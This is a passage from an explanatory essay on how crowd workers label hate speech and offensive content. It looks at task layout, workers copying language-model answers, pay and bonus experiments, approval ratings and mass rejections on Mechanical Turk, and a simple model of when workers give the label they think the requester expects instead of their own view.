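|---|---|---|
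| Both categories on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Workers found the least hate speech and the least offensive language when both categories were on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Marking a tweet as both hateful and offensive took an extra click on that screen, which may have deterred some workers. Workers may also have treated the two categories as alternatives because they appeared side by side.

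When workers went through all their tweets twice, they marked 59.0 per cent as offensive if asked about offensive language in the first pass and 54.4 per cent if asked in the second. An earlier experiment found a similar pattern for hate speech. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) described its design, in which 1,007 Prolific workers labelled 20 tweets. Workers marked 46.6 per cent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 per cent when it followed the one about offensive language.

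Eckman's slides on the five-layout experiment list "some evidence of fatigue or motivated misreporting" among its lessons. Fatigue seems the more likely cause of the second-pass drop, because a "yes" led to no extra questions in that layout. Kern and colleagues paid a fixed hourly wage, so their results show that workers' labels respond to layout and tiredness but cannot show how much paying per task adds.

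A worker who believes that a hate-speech team wants to find hate speech has a reason to click "hateful" to please the team. If that answer leads to a long follow-up form, the worker also has a reason to click "not hateful" to avoid the extra questions.

### Letting a language model answer

At 5 cents a label, a worker who spends five seconds per post copying a chatbot's answer would earn $36 an hour without reading any of the posts.

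In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West published the best-known early measurement of how often crowd workers use language models, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to summarise the abstracts of medical papers, and trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones. They estimated that workers had used a language model to produce 33 to 46 per cent of the 46 summaries. The lower figure counts only the summaries classified as machine-written with near certainty. The researchers also recorded keystrokes to check the classifier, which correctly classified as human all five summaries that involved no pasting.

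Two years later, the problem had become much worse on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people across the two platforms about drones and privacy. They found signs of language-model use, mainly copying and pasting, in the written answers of over 80 per cent of participants on Mechanical Turk and under 10 per cent on Prolific. They could not confirm any individual case, and their figures include people who used a model only to polish their own words.

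Neither low pay nor the approval threshold can explain that gap, because Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for the five-minute survey and set the threshold at 98 per cent on both platforms. The platforms may have attracted different people or policed them differently. On Prolific, asking workers not to use AI reduced detected use to zero. On Mechanical Turk, answer quality fell when the researchers disabled copying and pasting. A piece rate gives every worker a reason to use a model, but many evidently don't use one.

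These figures are for written answers and may not hold for labels. Clicking "hateful" takes so little effort that workers may not bother to consult a model, but those who do are harder to catch. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. Their most common clues were an AI-like style, overly fluent or generic wording, near-identical answers from several workers and leftover formatting, none of which can be seen in a clicked label.

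A requester who checks labels against an answer key might even prefer a language model's labels to a crowd worker's. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 people from CloudResearch's platform Connect labelled texts using the instructions from published studies. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep the workers from using language models. The workers agreed with the study's other human labellers less often than language models did. A worker who hands the job to a model may therefore save time and also submit labels that the requester is more likely to accept.

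Copying a model's labels may do little harm in a prescriptive task if the model applies the definition well. In a descriptive task, the label is no longer anyone's opinion. Workers who consult the same model will also tend to agree with each other, which raises Krippendorff's alpha. Copying may also change the labels. The workers hired by Hakimi and colleagues disagreed with many of GPT-5.2's anti-immigrant labels, so anyone who copied that model would have reported hostility they did not see.

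In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues found that workers who thought well of AI accepted more of its wrong figures than sceptical workers did.

### Whether higher pay improves labels

Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, a dissertation that reviews the research on labelling, cites seven publications which conclude that higher pay gets more work done but does not necessarily make it better. In one of the earliest experiments, Mason and Watts (2009) paid Mechanical Turk workers different amounts to put images in order and solve word puzzles. Better-paid workers completed more tasks but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others did.

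Another possible reason is that a higher piece rate also raises the cost of slowing down. Doubling the rate from 5 to 10 cents doubles the wage at every speed, but the extra 30 seconds on the woman-driver post now costs the worker 20 cents in pay from other labels instead of 10. A worker who wants to earn as much as possible therefore has just as much reason to hurry as before.

A worker aiming for a particular wage may spend longer on each label when it pays more. To earn $12 an hour, she has 15 seconds for each post at 5 cents a label and 30 seconds at 10 cents. Some workers do seem to think this way. Beck describes a study by Martin and colleagues (2014) of a Mechanical Turk forum where members found it more acceptable to rush badly paid tasks than properly paid ones. Pay also affects who takes the job, so a difference in quality between a low-paid task and a well-paid one may come from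 different workers rather than from the same workers trying harder.

Other experiments kept the basic rate and added a bonus for good work. Beck lists one study in which bonuses improved quality (Ho and colleagues, 2015) and three in which they did not. Ho and colleagues also found no effect on some tasks, and concluded that a bonus helps only if it is large enough to notice and if extra effort can improve the result, as in proofreading.

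In the same study, Mechanical Turk workers who were not offered a bonus still believed that a requester might reject poor work. Because they already thought their pay depended on quality, a bonus would give them less additional reason to do good work. The same bonus might have a larger effect on a platform where workers trust that they will be paid whatever they answer.

Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, for finishing among the most accurate 10 per cent. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small, the top 10 per cent may have been too hard to reach, or the workers may already have been doing their best.

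Laux and colleagues offered a £3 bonus and made it easier to win. They drew ten of a worker's 100 answers at random and paid the bonus if at least eight were correct. Workers with this offer spent 27 per cent longer on each image (3.14 seconds against 2.47) but were only slightly more accurate (80.1 per cent against 78.2).

The instructions affected accuracy far more than the bonus did. Accuracy was 85.6 per cent with the detailed rules, 76.8 per cent with an incomplete version and 74.9 per cent with the single sentence. The bonus had a statistically significant effect only among workers with the detailed rules, whose accuracy reached 86.7 per cent when they were also offered the bonus.

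Laux and colleagues give the basic pay as £4.50 for the whole study in one passage and £4.50 an hour in another, so it is hard to tell how generous the £3 bonus was. The labelling took less than five minutes on average, so a worker would have earned less than 40 pence for it at the hourly rate. If workers expected that rate, a bonus about eight times as large as their basic pay for the labelling produced roughly two more correct answers in 100.

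### What a bonus for accuracy rewards

In the wheelchair experiment, a worker's answer counted as correct if it matched the label the researchers had given the image using the detailed rules. One of these rules was that a ramp must have a handrail. If an entrance had a gentle ramp but no handrail, a worker with the single-sentence instruction might reasonably decide that a wheelchair user could get in without help and answer "barrier-free". The researchers would mark that answer wrong, even though nobody had told the worker about handrails.

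Laux and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key came from the same rules they gave to one group, but reply that the rules drew on German building codes and that a question like access for disabled people should not depend on each worker's interpretation. That is a fair defence for a prescriptive task, but the accuracy figures therefore measure how well workers followed the researchers' definition, and the bonus paid them to follow it. A worker who matched the researchers on 75 per cent of images would win the £3 bonus about half the time, and one who matched them on 86 per cent would win it about five times in six.

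This may be why the bonus did so little for workers with vaguer instructions. A bonus can get workers to look harder at a ramp, but they can't apply a handrail rule they have never seen. To do better, they would have had to guess what the researchers had in mind, with no feedback to guide their guesses.

If a requester pays a piece rate of 5 cents for any answer, a worker earns the same for "hateful" as for "not hateful", so the money gives her no reason to override her own view. It only makes the quicker answer more attractive. If payment depends on a correct answer, through a bonus or the threat of rejection, she has a reason to choose the label she thinks the requester expects.

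Suppose our worker considers the woman-driver post harmless but thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the requester's answer is "hateful". If the task pays a flat 5 cents, she loses no money by saying what she thinks. If the requester adds a 5-cent bonus for a correct answer, "hateful" is worth 8.5 cents on average and "not hateful" 6.5 cents. An honest answer then costs her 2 cents on average, which is what she earns in six seconds at $12 an hour. Many people would give up 2 cents to say what they believe, especially about a post they care about. But the bonus always favours the answer a worker expects the requester to have, and a worker with no strong opinion has little reason to choose another.

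None of these pay experiments collected workers' own labels and the expected labels separately, so none measured override. Most also used tasks with checkable answers, such as reading a figure from a table or finding a word in a puzzle. Extra effort on such tasks brings a worker closer to both the truth and the requester's answer, but thinking harder about a hateful joke may leave the worker more convinced that the requester is wrong.

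Descriptive moderation tasks ask workers for their opinions, which have no answer key, so a requester who wants to reward accuracy might pay a bonus for agreeing with the majority. That would give workers the same reason to guess each other's answers as they had under Mechanical Turk's agreement scores.

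## Approval ratings and the cost of a rejection

Missing a bonus costs a worker a few cents, but when a requester on Mechanical Turk rejected her labels, she lost the payment and her approval rating fell. The lower rating could shut her out of other requesters' jobs for days or weeks. If she had a short record, that could cost her far more than the unpaid labels.

### How an honest label could fail a check

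A requester could decide whether to approve a worker's labels by scoring her answers to gold questions, comparing her labels with other workers' labels, checking how long she took, or reading her work. An honest answer about a subjective post could fail any of these checks.

In Amazon's photo-moderation example, a worker has to match the requester on at least four of five gold questions. That is a sensible test if the five photos are clear cases. But suppose they are five posts like the woman-driver joke, and a quarter of honest people would disagree with the requester about each one. An honest worker would then have a 63 per cent chance of passing (0.75⁵ + 5 × 0.25 × 0.75⁴), so more than a third of honest workers would fail. If only a tenth would disagree about each post, 8 per cent would fail.

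In one version of the example, when a worker fails, the requester also excludes that worker's other 15 labels from the agreement calculation and offers the batch to another worker, up to three workers in all. On subjective posts, this tends to swap workers who disagree with the requester for workers who agree.

Comparing workers' labels with each other puts workers with minority views at a disadvantage, even when there is no answer key. Suppose 30 per cent of workers sincerely find the woman-driver post hateful, and three workers label it. A worker who finds it hateful will be outvoted 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), while one who finds it harmless will be outvoted 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

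Time checks do not depend on the answer, so they do not single out dissenters in the same way. But a rule that rejects the fastest and slowest 5 per cent will reject one worker in ten however good their labels are, and one of them may have been slow because they reread the definition before deciding that it did not cover a joke. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed Mechanical Turk workers about such rules. Of those who answered, 22.4 per cent said a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. Many did not use a minimum time to think harder, since 41.5 per cent said they did other things until the time was up. The paper quotes a Reddit user who responded to a warning about "speeders" by making lunch and checking text messages before submitting.

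A requester who read a worker's labels could judge each one separately, or approve or reject them all at once. Amazon Mechanical Turk told requesters that they could approve everything from a worker with a very high rating without reviewing all of it. A requester might therefore reject a newcomer's whole batch over a couple of disputed labels in a sample, but approve the same labels from a veteran without looking at them.

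Amazon discouraged harsh rejections but did not prevent them. Amazon Mechanical Turk's guide for requesters, *Approving and rejecting work*, recommended rejecting only workers who were clearly making no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise workers for misunderstanding what the requester wanted. The platform's *Participation Agreement* required "good cause" for a rejection but left requesters and workers to settle their own disputes. It also required workers to use their "independent judgment", but a requester could reject that judgement as wrong, pay nothing for it and still own the label.

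The worker's only remedy for a rejection was to write to the requester, who could reverse it within 30 days of her submitting the task. A cautious worker could avoid the problem by returning a task instead of submitting it, because Amazon did not count returned tasks against her rating. But she lost the time she had spent on the task, and her honest label stayed out of the dataset, as it would have after an override.

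### Ninety-nine approvals for every rejection

To keep a rating of 99 per cent, a worker needs 99 approved tasks for every rejected one. A rating of 98 per cent takes 49 approvals per rejection, and 95 per cent takes 19.

A worker with 990 approvals from 1,000 tasks has a rating of 99 per cent. If a requester then rejects a batch of 20 labels, her rating falls to 990 out of 1,020, or 97.06 per cent. With 30 rejections, she needs 2,970 approvals to return to 99 per cent, so she has to complete another 1,980 tasks without a rejection. At 15 seconds each, that takes eight and a quarter hours.

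The same 20 rejections would affect other workers differently:

| Approved tasks before the batch | Rating after 20 rejections | Approvals needed to reach 99% again | Time at 15 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 83.33% | 1,880 | 7.8 hours |
| 990 of 1,000 | 97.06% | 1,980 | 8.3 hours |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 98.04% | 980 | 4.1 hours |
| 5,000 of 5,000 | 99.60% | none | none |
| 99,500 of 100,000 | 99.48% | none | none |

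The worker with 99,500 approvals could have another 505 tasks rejected before her rating fell below 99 per cent, so if she marks the woman-driver post "not hateful" and the requester rejects her answer, she loses only 5 cents. A single rejection would put the worker with 990 approvals below 99 per cent.

The eight hours of recovery are paid work, so her loss is the difference between what she earns during them and what she could have earned with her old rating. If the jobs still open to her pay $4 an hour instead of $12, she loses $66 while she recovers, compared with $1 for the rejected batch. Each further rejection adds 99 tasks, or about 25 minutes, and costs her another $3.30. A worker in that position has much more reason to give the expected label than if she were risking only 5 cents.

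Newcomers therefore had the most to fear from dissent, which fits P-6's remark that his long experience gave him some power in the system. Experience gave only partial protection, however. Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023) quotes a worker with more than 210,000 approved tasks and a rating of 99.9 per cent who still feared being unfairly suspended and losing years of earnings. Some beginners, though, may not yet have cared about a rating they had barely started to build.

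### What requesters required

How much a fall to 97.06 per cent mattered depended on the minimum rating requesters required. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021) found that requesters of language-labelling tasks who used approval ratings generally asked for more than 95 per cent. A worker at 97.06 per cent would have kept access to all the jobs with that threshold. But Stanford Social Innovation Review reported that most requesters wanted at least 99 per cent. If so, she would have lost most of her options.

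Many requesters also set a minimum number of approved tasks. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, examined Amazon's advice, guides for researchers and workers' forums, and concluded that requesters commonly required 5,000 or more. Jobs with any such minimum paid a median of $4.14 an hour, well above the figure for the whole platform. Newcomers therefore had to complete thousands of badly paid tasks, with few rejections, to qualify for the better ones.

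Workers on Reddit reported taking between a month and a year to reach 5,000 approvals, with a median of 2.25 months. Kummerfeld estimated that this meant almost 200 hours of work at 20 hours a week, or 140 seconds per task. At that pace, the 1,980 approvals needed to recover would take 77 hours, or nearly four weeks of part-time work, which is much longer than the table suggests. Real workers are slower because they have to find tasks and can't label short posts all day. The estimate rests on a handful of forum threads, but 15 seconds per task is clearly optimistic.

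Kummerfeld also suggests that experienced workers may leave the most unpleasant jobs, such as those with unsavoury content, to people still building a record. If so, moderation labels would come disproportionately from the workers a rejection would harm most. The study did not test this, and some moderation projects kept newcomers out. Hettiachchi and colleagues, for instance, required their interviewees to have completed more than 1,000 tasks. Fear of damaging a short record probably affected cheap commercial labelling more than research datasets with strict entry rules.

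### Whether high ratings meant better labels

Requesters used approval ratings because they seemed to work. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of *Reputation as a sufficient condition for data quality on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti, 2014), a requester could find reliable and productive workers by requiring an approval rating of 95 per cent and 500 approved tasks.

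Kummerfeld later found that a cutoff of 95 per cent was too low. He gave two language tasks to workers in 15 groups, divided by approval rating (97 to 98, 98 to 99, or 99 to 100 per cent) and by number of approved tasks. In one task, 216 workers marked every mention of two people or things in a 244-word document. Fewer than a quarter of those rated below 99 per cent scored at least 80, which Kummerfeld considered a good effort. In the other task, 224 workers judged how positive or negative ten pieces of text were, and those rated below 99 per cent again did consistently worse.

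The number of approved tasks mattered less. Kummerfeld concluded that requesters could lower the minimum to 2,500 approved tasks without much loss of quality, and perhaps further for some tasks. On the sentiment task, highly rated workers with either few or many approvals did better than those in between.

Most groups had about 15 people, so one person can shift a group's result by about seven percentage points. The drop in results for approval ratings below 99 per cent is more convincing than the differences between individual groups because it appeared in both tasks. Even when Kummerfeld repeated the document task with 92 workers who had at least a 99 per cent rating and 1,000 approvals, 32 of them still scored below 80. In addition, 657 people opened the document task and returned it unfinished. More of them came from the groups that scored well, so some of the difference between groups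 may reflect who gave up.

The implications of these results for moderation are less clear. Kummerfeld scored workers against answers from existing datasets. That makes sense for the document task, where a pronoun usually refers to one person. But the sentiment scores came from earlier crowd workers, so someone who honestly read a sentence as more positive than those workers did would count as less accurate. On such a task, a high approval rating may partly predict whether a worker gives the usual answer.

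Rejections for dissent could produce this pattern even among equally careful workers. Suppose two workers each complete 1,000 tasks and each have five rejected for mistakes. One of them has another ten rejected because requesters disagreed with her about subjective posts. Her approval rating is 98.5 per cent and the other worker's is 99.5 per cent, so a 99 per cent threshold excludes only her. Excluding her may do little harm in a prescriptive task, but in a descriptive one it removes some of the opinions the requester wanted to collect.

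Nobody has measured how often requesters on Mechanical Turk rejected work for dissent rather than poor quality. If most rejections were for carelessness, as Kummerfeld's results suggest for his two tasks, the approval threshold would exclude many bad labellers for each honest dissenter. A requester could still prefer another filter for subjective work. Kummerfeld also warned that his findings might encourage higher thresholds and leave workers more exposed to unfair rejections.

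### How workers tried to avoid rejection

In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed comments that workers were asked to make on Mechanical Turk's participation agreement. The researchers had translated parts of it into plain English and opened a discussion of each. Of 1,092 comments from 391 American workers, 437 concerned rejection. That share is weak evidence of how often workers thought about rejection unprompted, because 303 of the 437 came from the two discussions about rejected work, one on who owns it and one on the requester's right not to pay for it.

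The comments are more useful as an account of what workers feared and what they did about it. Most of the reasons they gave for unfair rejections were unrelated to opinions. Some tasks had technical faults. For example, one requester rejected a survey for lacking a translation that no one had asked for. Other requesters gave no reason, never replied, or were new and did not know what they were doing. Workers generally accepted rejections of careless or dishonest work, and one reported that a requester had reversed a rejection after the worker wrote to ask about it.

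Unclear standards are the issue most relevant to subjective labels. One worker asked how people who genuinely tried and failed would "know exactly what they did wrong to correct it for future work". If a requester rejects, without comment, a worker's "not hateful" label for a joke, she can't tell whether she misread the guidelines or the requester disagrees with her about the joke. Each would call for a different change next time.

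Most of the strategies that McInnis and colleagues describe involve choosing work carefully. Workers avoided unfamiliar requesters, shared reviews of bad ones, and preferred short, concrete tasks with clear standards. There are no clear standards for deciding whether a joke is hateful unless the guidelines are detailed. Careful workers may therefore have avoided vague moderation tasks, which would change who supplied the labels before anyone had to choose between their own label and the expected one.

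Workers also adjusted what they submitted. One used a character counter to write 50 characters more than a requester's minimum. Padding an answer doesn't change the opinion in it, so this is a milder adjustment than an override. None of the comments in the published account describes a worker changing a moderation label to avoid rejection.

### One worker in five and untruthful answers

The survey by Huang and colleagues comes closer to that behaviour, but not as close as its most striking figure suggests. They paid American Mechanical Turk workers $2.50 for a survey of about ten minutes. They required a 97 per cent approval rating and at least 100 completed tasks, partly to hear from people whom stricter filters would exclude. They received 207 responses and kept 148 after dropping 59 as spam or incomplete.

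These workers accepted approval thresholds in principle. When asked what rating a requester could reasonably demand, they gave a median of 98 per cent and a mean of 93.6 per cent, so at least half accepted a very strict filter. People with ratings below 97 per cent could not take part, and they might have answered differently. In forum posts that the researchers collected, workers called a 99 per cent threshold unreasonable because requesters often reject work without a sensible explanation. They also pointed out that the same few rejections hurt a new worker much more than an experienced one.

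Respondents were frustrated by unexplained and automatic rejections and tried to avoid requesters known for them. When the survey asked what would most encourage them to put more effort into a task, 40.1 per cent chose the requester's approval rate, meaning the share of submitted work that the requester accepted, and 36.2 per cent said the rate would affect whether they started a task.

The survey also included a list of question types that might cause workers to answer untruthfully. In response, 20.4 per cent ticked "questions containing offensive content", which the form illustrated with tasks that involve identifying harmful language. This was probably 31 workers, because the published percentages fit a total of 152 people rather than 148.

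About a fifth of these workers admitted that such tasks could lead them to give an untruthful answer. Their responses do not establish what share of hate-speech labels are false, because the workers were not asked how often they answered untruthfully. If they were untruthful about one post in 100 and all workers labelled the same number of posts, about 0.2 per cent of labels would be false. If they were untruthful about every second post, about 10 per cent would be false.

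The answers also do not show which labels the workers gave or why. A separate question about when people would answer untruthfully listed two reasons, a violation of privacy and a fear that someone might use the answers against them, and included a box for other reasons. It did not list rejection. The 20.4 per cent could include workers who gave the expected label to protect their rating, clicked at random to get through upsetting posts, or lied about their own experience of abuse.

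The true share could be higher or lower. Spam removal probably missed some careless respondents, who may have ticked any box. Others may have hesitated to admit to a requester that they had given false answers. To connect the figure with approval ratings, the researchers would have had to ask why workers were untruthful about offensive content, or compare workers near an approval threshold with workers well above it.

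Avoiding tasks was slightly more common than being untruthful. In response to another question, 23.7 per cent said offensive content could make them decide not to complete a task.

### Mass rejections

Requesters sometimes rejected work for reasons unrelated to the workers' answers. Workers called it a mass rejection when a requester refused all or nearly all the work in a batch, and the workers' group Turkopticon campaigned against the practice for years.

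In the best-documented case of mass rejection, a requester called AI Insights ran one batch of tasks in 2022 and approved the work, which gave it an approval rate of 99 per cent. On 19 August it posted more than 70,000 further tasks, which Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk* describes as simple choice tasks. Workers saw the high rate and hurried to complete them, some doing hundreds. AI Insights rejected the work almost at once. According to Turkopticon's *Newsletter 27* (2023), it did so deliberately because of an error in its code. Its approval rate fell to 5 per cent the next day.

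Turkopticon asked affected workers to fill in a form, and 35 reported a total of 3,639 rejected submissions, an average of 104 each. A worker with 104 rejections needs 10,296 approvals to reach a 99 per cent approval rating, which is more than the highest minimum number of approvals that Amazon's website offered requesters as a standard option. Four of the 35 had rejections overturned. The reversals began and ended on a single day, more than 40 days after the rejections, although workers had always heard that the limit was 30 days. Turkopticon could not find out who had made the reversals.

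*Managed by code* quotes a worker whose rating fell to 96 per cent after a requester rejected all 57 of their tasks. The worker reckoned that it would take 5,000 more tasks to get back to 99 per cent. That is roughly right, since a 99 per cent rating with 57 rejections requires 5,643 approvals, and a worker at 96 per cent would already have about 1,370, leaving about 4,270 to earn. The worker had asked whether a tiger should count if the photo was blurry but the animal was still recognisable, and had received no answer. A moderator unsure how to label a borderline joke would have been in the same position.

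Another worker, who joined the day before, had eight tasks rejected and believed it would take 7,000 or 8,000 approvals to recover. In fact 792 would have been enough, about a tenth as many. Turkopticon altered the quotation to protect the worker's identity, so these numbers may not be the original ones. Workers' labels are influenced by how hard they think it is to recover from rejections, not by how hard it actually is.

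A mass rejection gives workers no direct reason to override their own judgment, because a worker who submits the expected label loses her pay along with everyone else. But it lowers her approval rating to near or below the threshold, leaving her without the margin to risk an honest answer on later subjective posts. It may also teach her to avoid new requesters, as the workers in *Taking a HIT* did.

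Turkopticon's *END THE HARM OF MASS REJECTIONS* accepted that there were bad workers and asked Amazon to limit how many rejections from one mass rejection could count against a worker's rating, rather than to abolish rejections. By March 2022, Turkopticon's *Newsletter 17* (2022) reported more than 2,200 signatures for the campaign. A later post, *Mass rejections are still very real*, describes another case in which some workers had their rejections reversed, others saw the work disappear from their accounts, and others got nothing. By then, Turkopticon had operated for years with little communication from Amazon.

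### Ratings on the platforms that remain

Prolific, like Mechanical Turk, has approval ratings, and Xu and Malkin set a threshold of 98 per cent there. Where a platform calculates the rating as a share of all reviewed work, a rejection again lowers it more for workers with a short record than for those with a long one. On CloudResearch's Connect, participants rate studies, which gives workers some of the information that Mechanical Turk workers had to collect themselves through Turkopticon.

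The risk of giving an honest label depends on the grounds for rejection as well as the arithmetic of approval ratings. A requester who can reject any answer that seems wrong has a great deal of power over workers' opinions, unless someone independent hears appeals. That power is small if the requester can reject work only for lack of effort, even when the approval threshold is 99 per cent. The risk also depends on the requester's own terms. Hakimi and colleagues, for example, paid for every answer, whether or not they accepted it.

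The closure also removed the protection that a long record of approvals gave workers against rejections. A former Mechanical Turk worker with 99,500 approvals presumably starts a new record when she joins another platform, and for her first few thousand tasks a rejected batch will hurt her approval rating as much as it would any beginner's.

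## How workers guess the expected answer, and when they give it

A worker can set aside her own view and give the label the requester wants only if she has some idea what that label is. Requesters rarely state it for a particular post, so she has to guess it from the task and from what happened to her earlier work, then decide whether to give that label.

### Where the guess comes from

A detailed definition is the most obvious clue to the expected answer. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, workers agreed more on labels when they had full guidelines, but not when they had only a one-sentence definition.

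Examples can fill some of the gap, but requesters tend to pick easy ones. One worker surveyed by Huang and colleagues complained that requesters "often skimp on these or only provide super basic, obvious examples". A death threat marked "hateful" would not help anyone label the woman-driver post, but a sexist joke with the same label would help a great deal, even if the requester had chosen it without much thought.

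Workers can also guess what the requester expects from the answer options. If a form offers five kinds of hate speech and one harmless option, they may infer that the team expects to find plenty of hate. Workers in the misogyny study marked more tweets as hateful on a form like this than when they chose between two labels. Some may have been responding to what they thought the team expected, but random clicking would also have produced a rise.

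Many requesters test workers before the paid work begins. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) interviewed 52 people who had posted AI-related tasks on platforms such as Mechanical Turk, and found that they often relied on improvised qualification tasks to select workers who would supply "good" data. A worker who passes such a test has some evidence that the requester reads posts as she does, but one who fails it over a borderline joke may conclude the opposite and label the next requester's jokes more harshly. Ordinary tasks can have the same effect, as they did for P-4, the interviewee whose idea of hate speech came partly from earlier jobs.

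Forums and reviews of requesters are more useful for guessing how readily a requester will reject work than for guessing the expected answer. Huang and colleagues quote a Reddit user who called low-paying requesters "trigger happy" with rejections. Workers who believe this have reason to be careful with low-paying tasks.

### When there is little to go on

Workers told Huang and colleagues that sentiment and other subjective ratings often confused them. When asked what would have helped, 69.1 per cent wanted to know the purpose of the question, 50.0 per cent wanted more context and 34.9 per cent wanted to know which platform would use the labels.

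Huang and colleagues recommend that requesters explain the purpose of subjective tasks. A conscientious worker needs this information to apply a vague standard sensibly, but it also helps anyone trying to guess the expected label. The advice is good for prescriptive tasks. In a descriptive task, however, a worker who learns that her labels will train a filter to protect women has a new reason to mark the woman-driver post "hateful", whatever she thinks of it.

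Workers without enough guidance can ask for more, as P-4 did, though Rothschild and colleagues write that requesters have discouraged workers from sharing their perspectives. Workers can also put in less effort or skip the job. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 31.6 per cent said that the difficulty of understanding a task affected how hard they worked on it, and 26.3 per cent said it affected whether they started.

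If she stays and has only the post to go on, her own reaction is usually her best evidence of how the requester will react. If she finds the joke harmless, she will tend to assume that other people do too, so her own label will match the one she thinks the requester expects. The two labels differ when a clue suggests that the requester sees the post another way.

### What the expected label is worth

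Suppose our worker finds the woman-driver post harmless but suspects that the requester wants "hateful". A simple model shows how much she gains, on average, by giving the expected label. It uses five quantities:

- q is her confidence that the requester wants "hateful", from 0.5 (no idea) to 1 (certain).
- A is the chance that the requester accepts a label that matches the reviewer's.
- B is the chance that the requester accepts a label that does not match.
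- w is the pay for the label.
- F is the future earnings that a rejection would cost her.

If she submits "hateful", she matches the reviewer with probability q and fails to match with probability 1 − q. Her chance of acceptance is therefore qA + (1 − q)B. If she submits "not hateful", the probabilities swap, and her chance is (1 − q)A + qB. Subtracting one from the other leaves (2q − 1)(A − B), which is how much the expected label improves her chance of acceptance. Acceptance brings her w and spares her the loss of F, so

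gain = (2q − 1)(A − B)(w + F)

She gives the expected answer instead of her own when this gain is more than she would give up to record what she really thinks. She might give up nothing for a post she barely cares about and a dollar for one she feels strongly about.

The following example uses invented numbers. Let A be 0.98, because requesters reject a few matching labels through software faults or time limits. Let B be 0.80, because they check only some of the work and let most mismatches through. The label pays 5 cents, and a rejection costs the worker $2 in future earnings, less than the $3.30 in the earlier example of a worker below a 99 per cent rating. If the worker is 90 per cent sure that the expected answer is "hateful", that label has a 96.2 per cent chance of acceptance, and "not hateful" has an 81.8 per cent chance. Acceptance brings the 5-cent payment and avoids the $2 loss,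 so the difference of 14.4 percentage points is worth about 30 cents, nearly six times what the label pays.

| Situation | q | A | B | w + F | Gain from the expected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong clue, costly rejection | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.80 | $2.05 | 29.5 cents |
| Weak clue, costly rejection | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.80 | $2.05 | 7.4 cents |
| No clue, costly rejection | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.80 | $2.05 | nothing |
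| Strong clue, rejection costs only the pay | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.80 | $0.05 | 0.7 cents |
| Strong clue, requester rejects every mismatch | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0 | $2.05 | $1.61 |
| Strong clue, requester accepts everything | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | $2.05 | nothing |

The pay for the label hardly matters here. Raising it from 5 to 10 cents would increase the gain in the top row by less than a cent. Most of the pressure comes from F, the harm to the worker's future, and from A − B, how much acceptance depends on the answer.

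### Who would override

A veteran whose rating can absorb hundreds of rejections has an F close to zero. Her experience probably makes her better at guessing what requesters want, but even if she were certain, she would gain only 0.9 cents by deferring. A newcomer has more to lose but may not yet know what requesters expect. The pressure to defer should therefore be greatest on someone who has done enough tasks to guess well but whose rating is still close to a threshold.

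The more a worker values recording her own opinion, the surer she must be of the expected label before she gives it instead. If a rejection costs $2, a worker who would give up 10 cents to record her opinion switches to the expected label once she is about 64 per cent sure of it. One who would give up 20 cents switches at 77 per cent. A worker who would give up more than 37 cents never switches, because she gains only 37 cents by switching even when she is certain of the expected label. The same worker can therefore defer on most posts and keep her own label on a few, as P-8 said she did.

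A worker is less likely to override her own judgement if vague instructions leave her with no idea what the requester wants. A vague definition is riskier when it comes with a strong hint, such as an earlier rejection or a job title that suggests the posts contain hate speech. She then has little guidance for an honest judgement but a good idea of which label is safer. Detailed guidelines also make her confident about the expected label, but in a prescriptive task the requester wants her to follow them.

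An unexplained rejection can provide that hint. Suppose she has no idea how the requester sees the joke, marks it "not hateful", and the requester rejects that one label. With the numbers above, requesters reject 20 per cent of mismatches and 2 per cent of matches, so a rejection is ten times as likely if the requester disagreed with her. She should now be 91 per cent sure that the requester wanted "hateful", and on the next similar joke the expected label is again worth about 30 cents. An approval would have raised her confidence that the requester agreed with her only from 50 to 55 per cent, because requesters also approve most mismatches.

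This calculation assumes that she knows which label caused the rejection. If the requester refuses a whole batch of 20, she can't tell whether her label for the joke contributed. She also learns less from a rejection if she thinks requesters often reject good work. If she thought they rejected a tenth of matching labels instead of a fiftieth, her confidence after the rejection would be 67 per cent.

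Workers labelling 250 tweets an hour don't do these sums for each one. They are more likely to follow a rule of thumb, such as P-9's policy of giving the "overlord" what he wants. A worker with that rule would give the expected answer even on posts where an honest label would cost them less than a cent.

### When leaving pays better

The example so far assumes that the worker must choose one of two labels, but on Mechanical Turk she could also return the task without harming her rating. With the numbers above, returning it would have been her best choice. Giving the expected label has a 96.2 per cent chance of earning her 5 cents and a 3.8 per cent chance of costing her $2, for an average loss of 2.8 cents. Giving her own label loses her 32.3 cents on average. If she returns the task, she loses only the seconds she has spent on it.

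How much a rejection costs therefore determines which choice makes financial sense:

| Cost of a rejection in future earnings | Own label | Expected label | Best choice for money alone |
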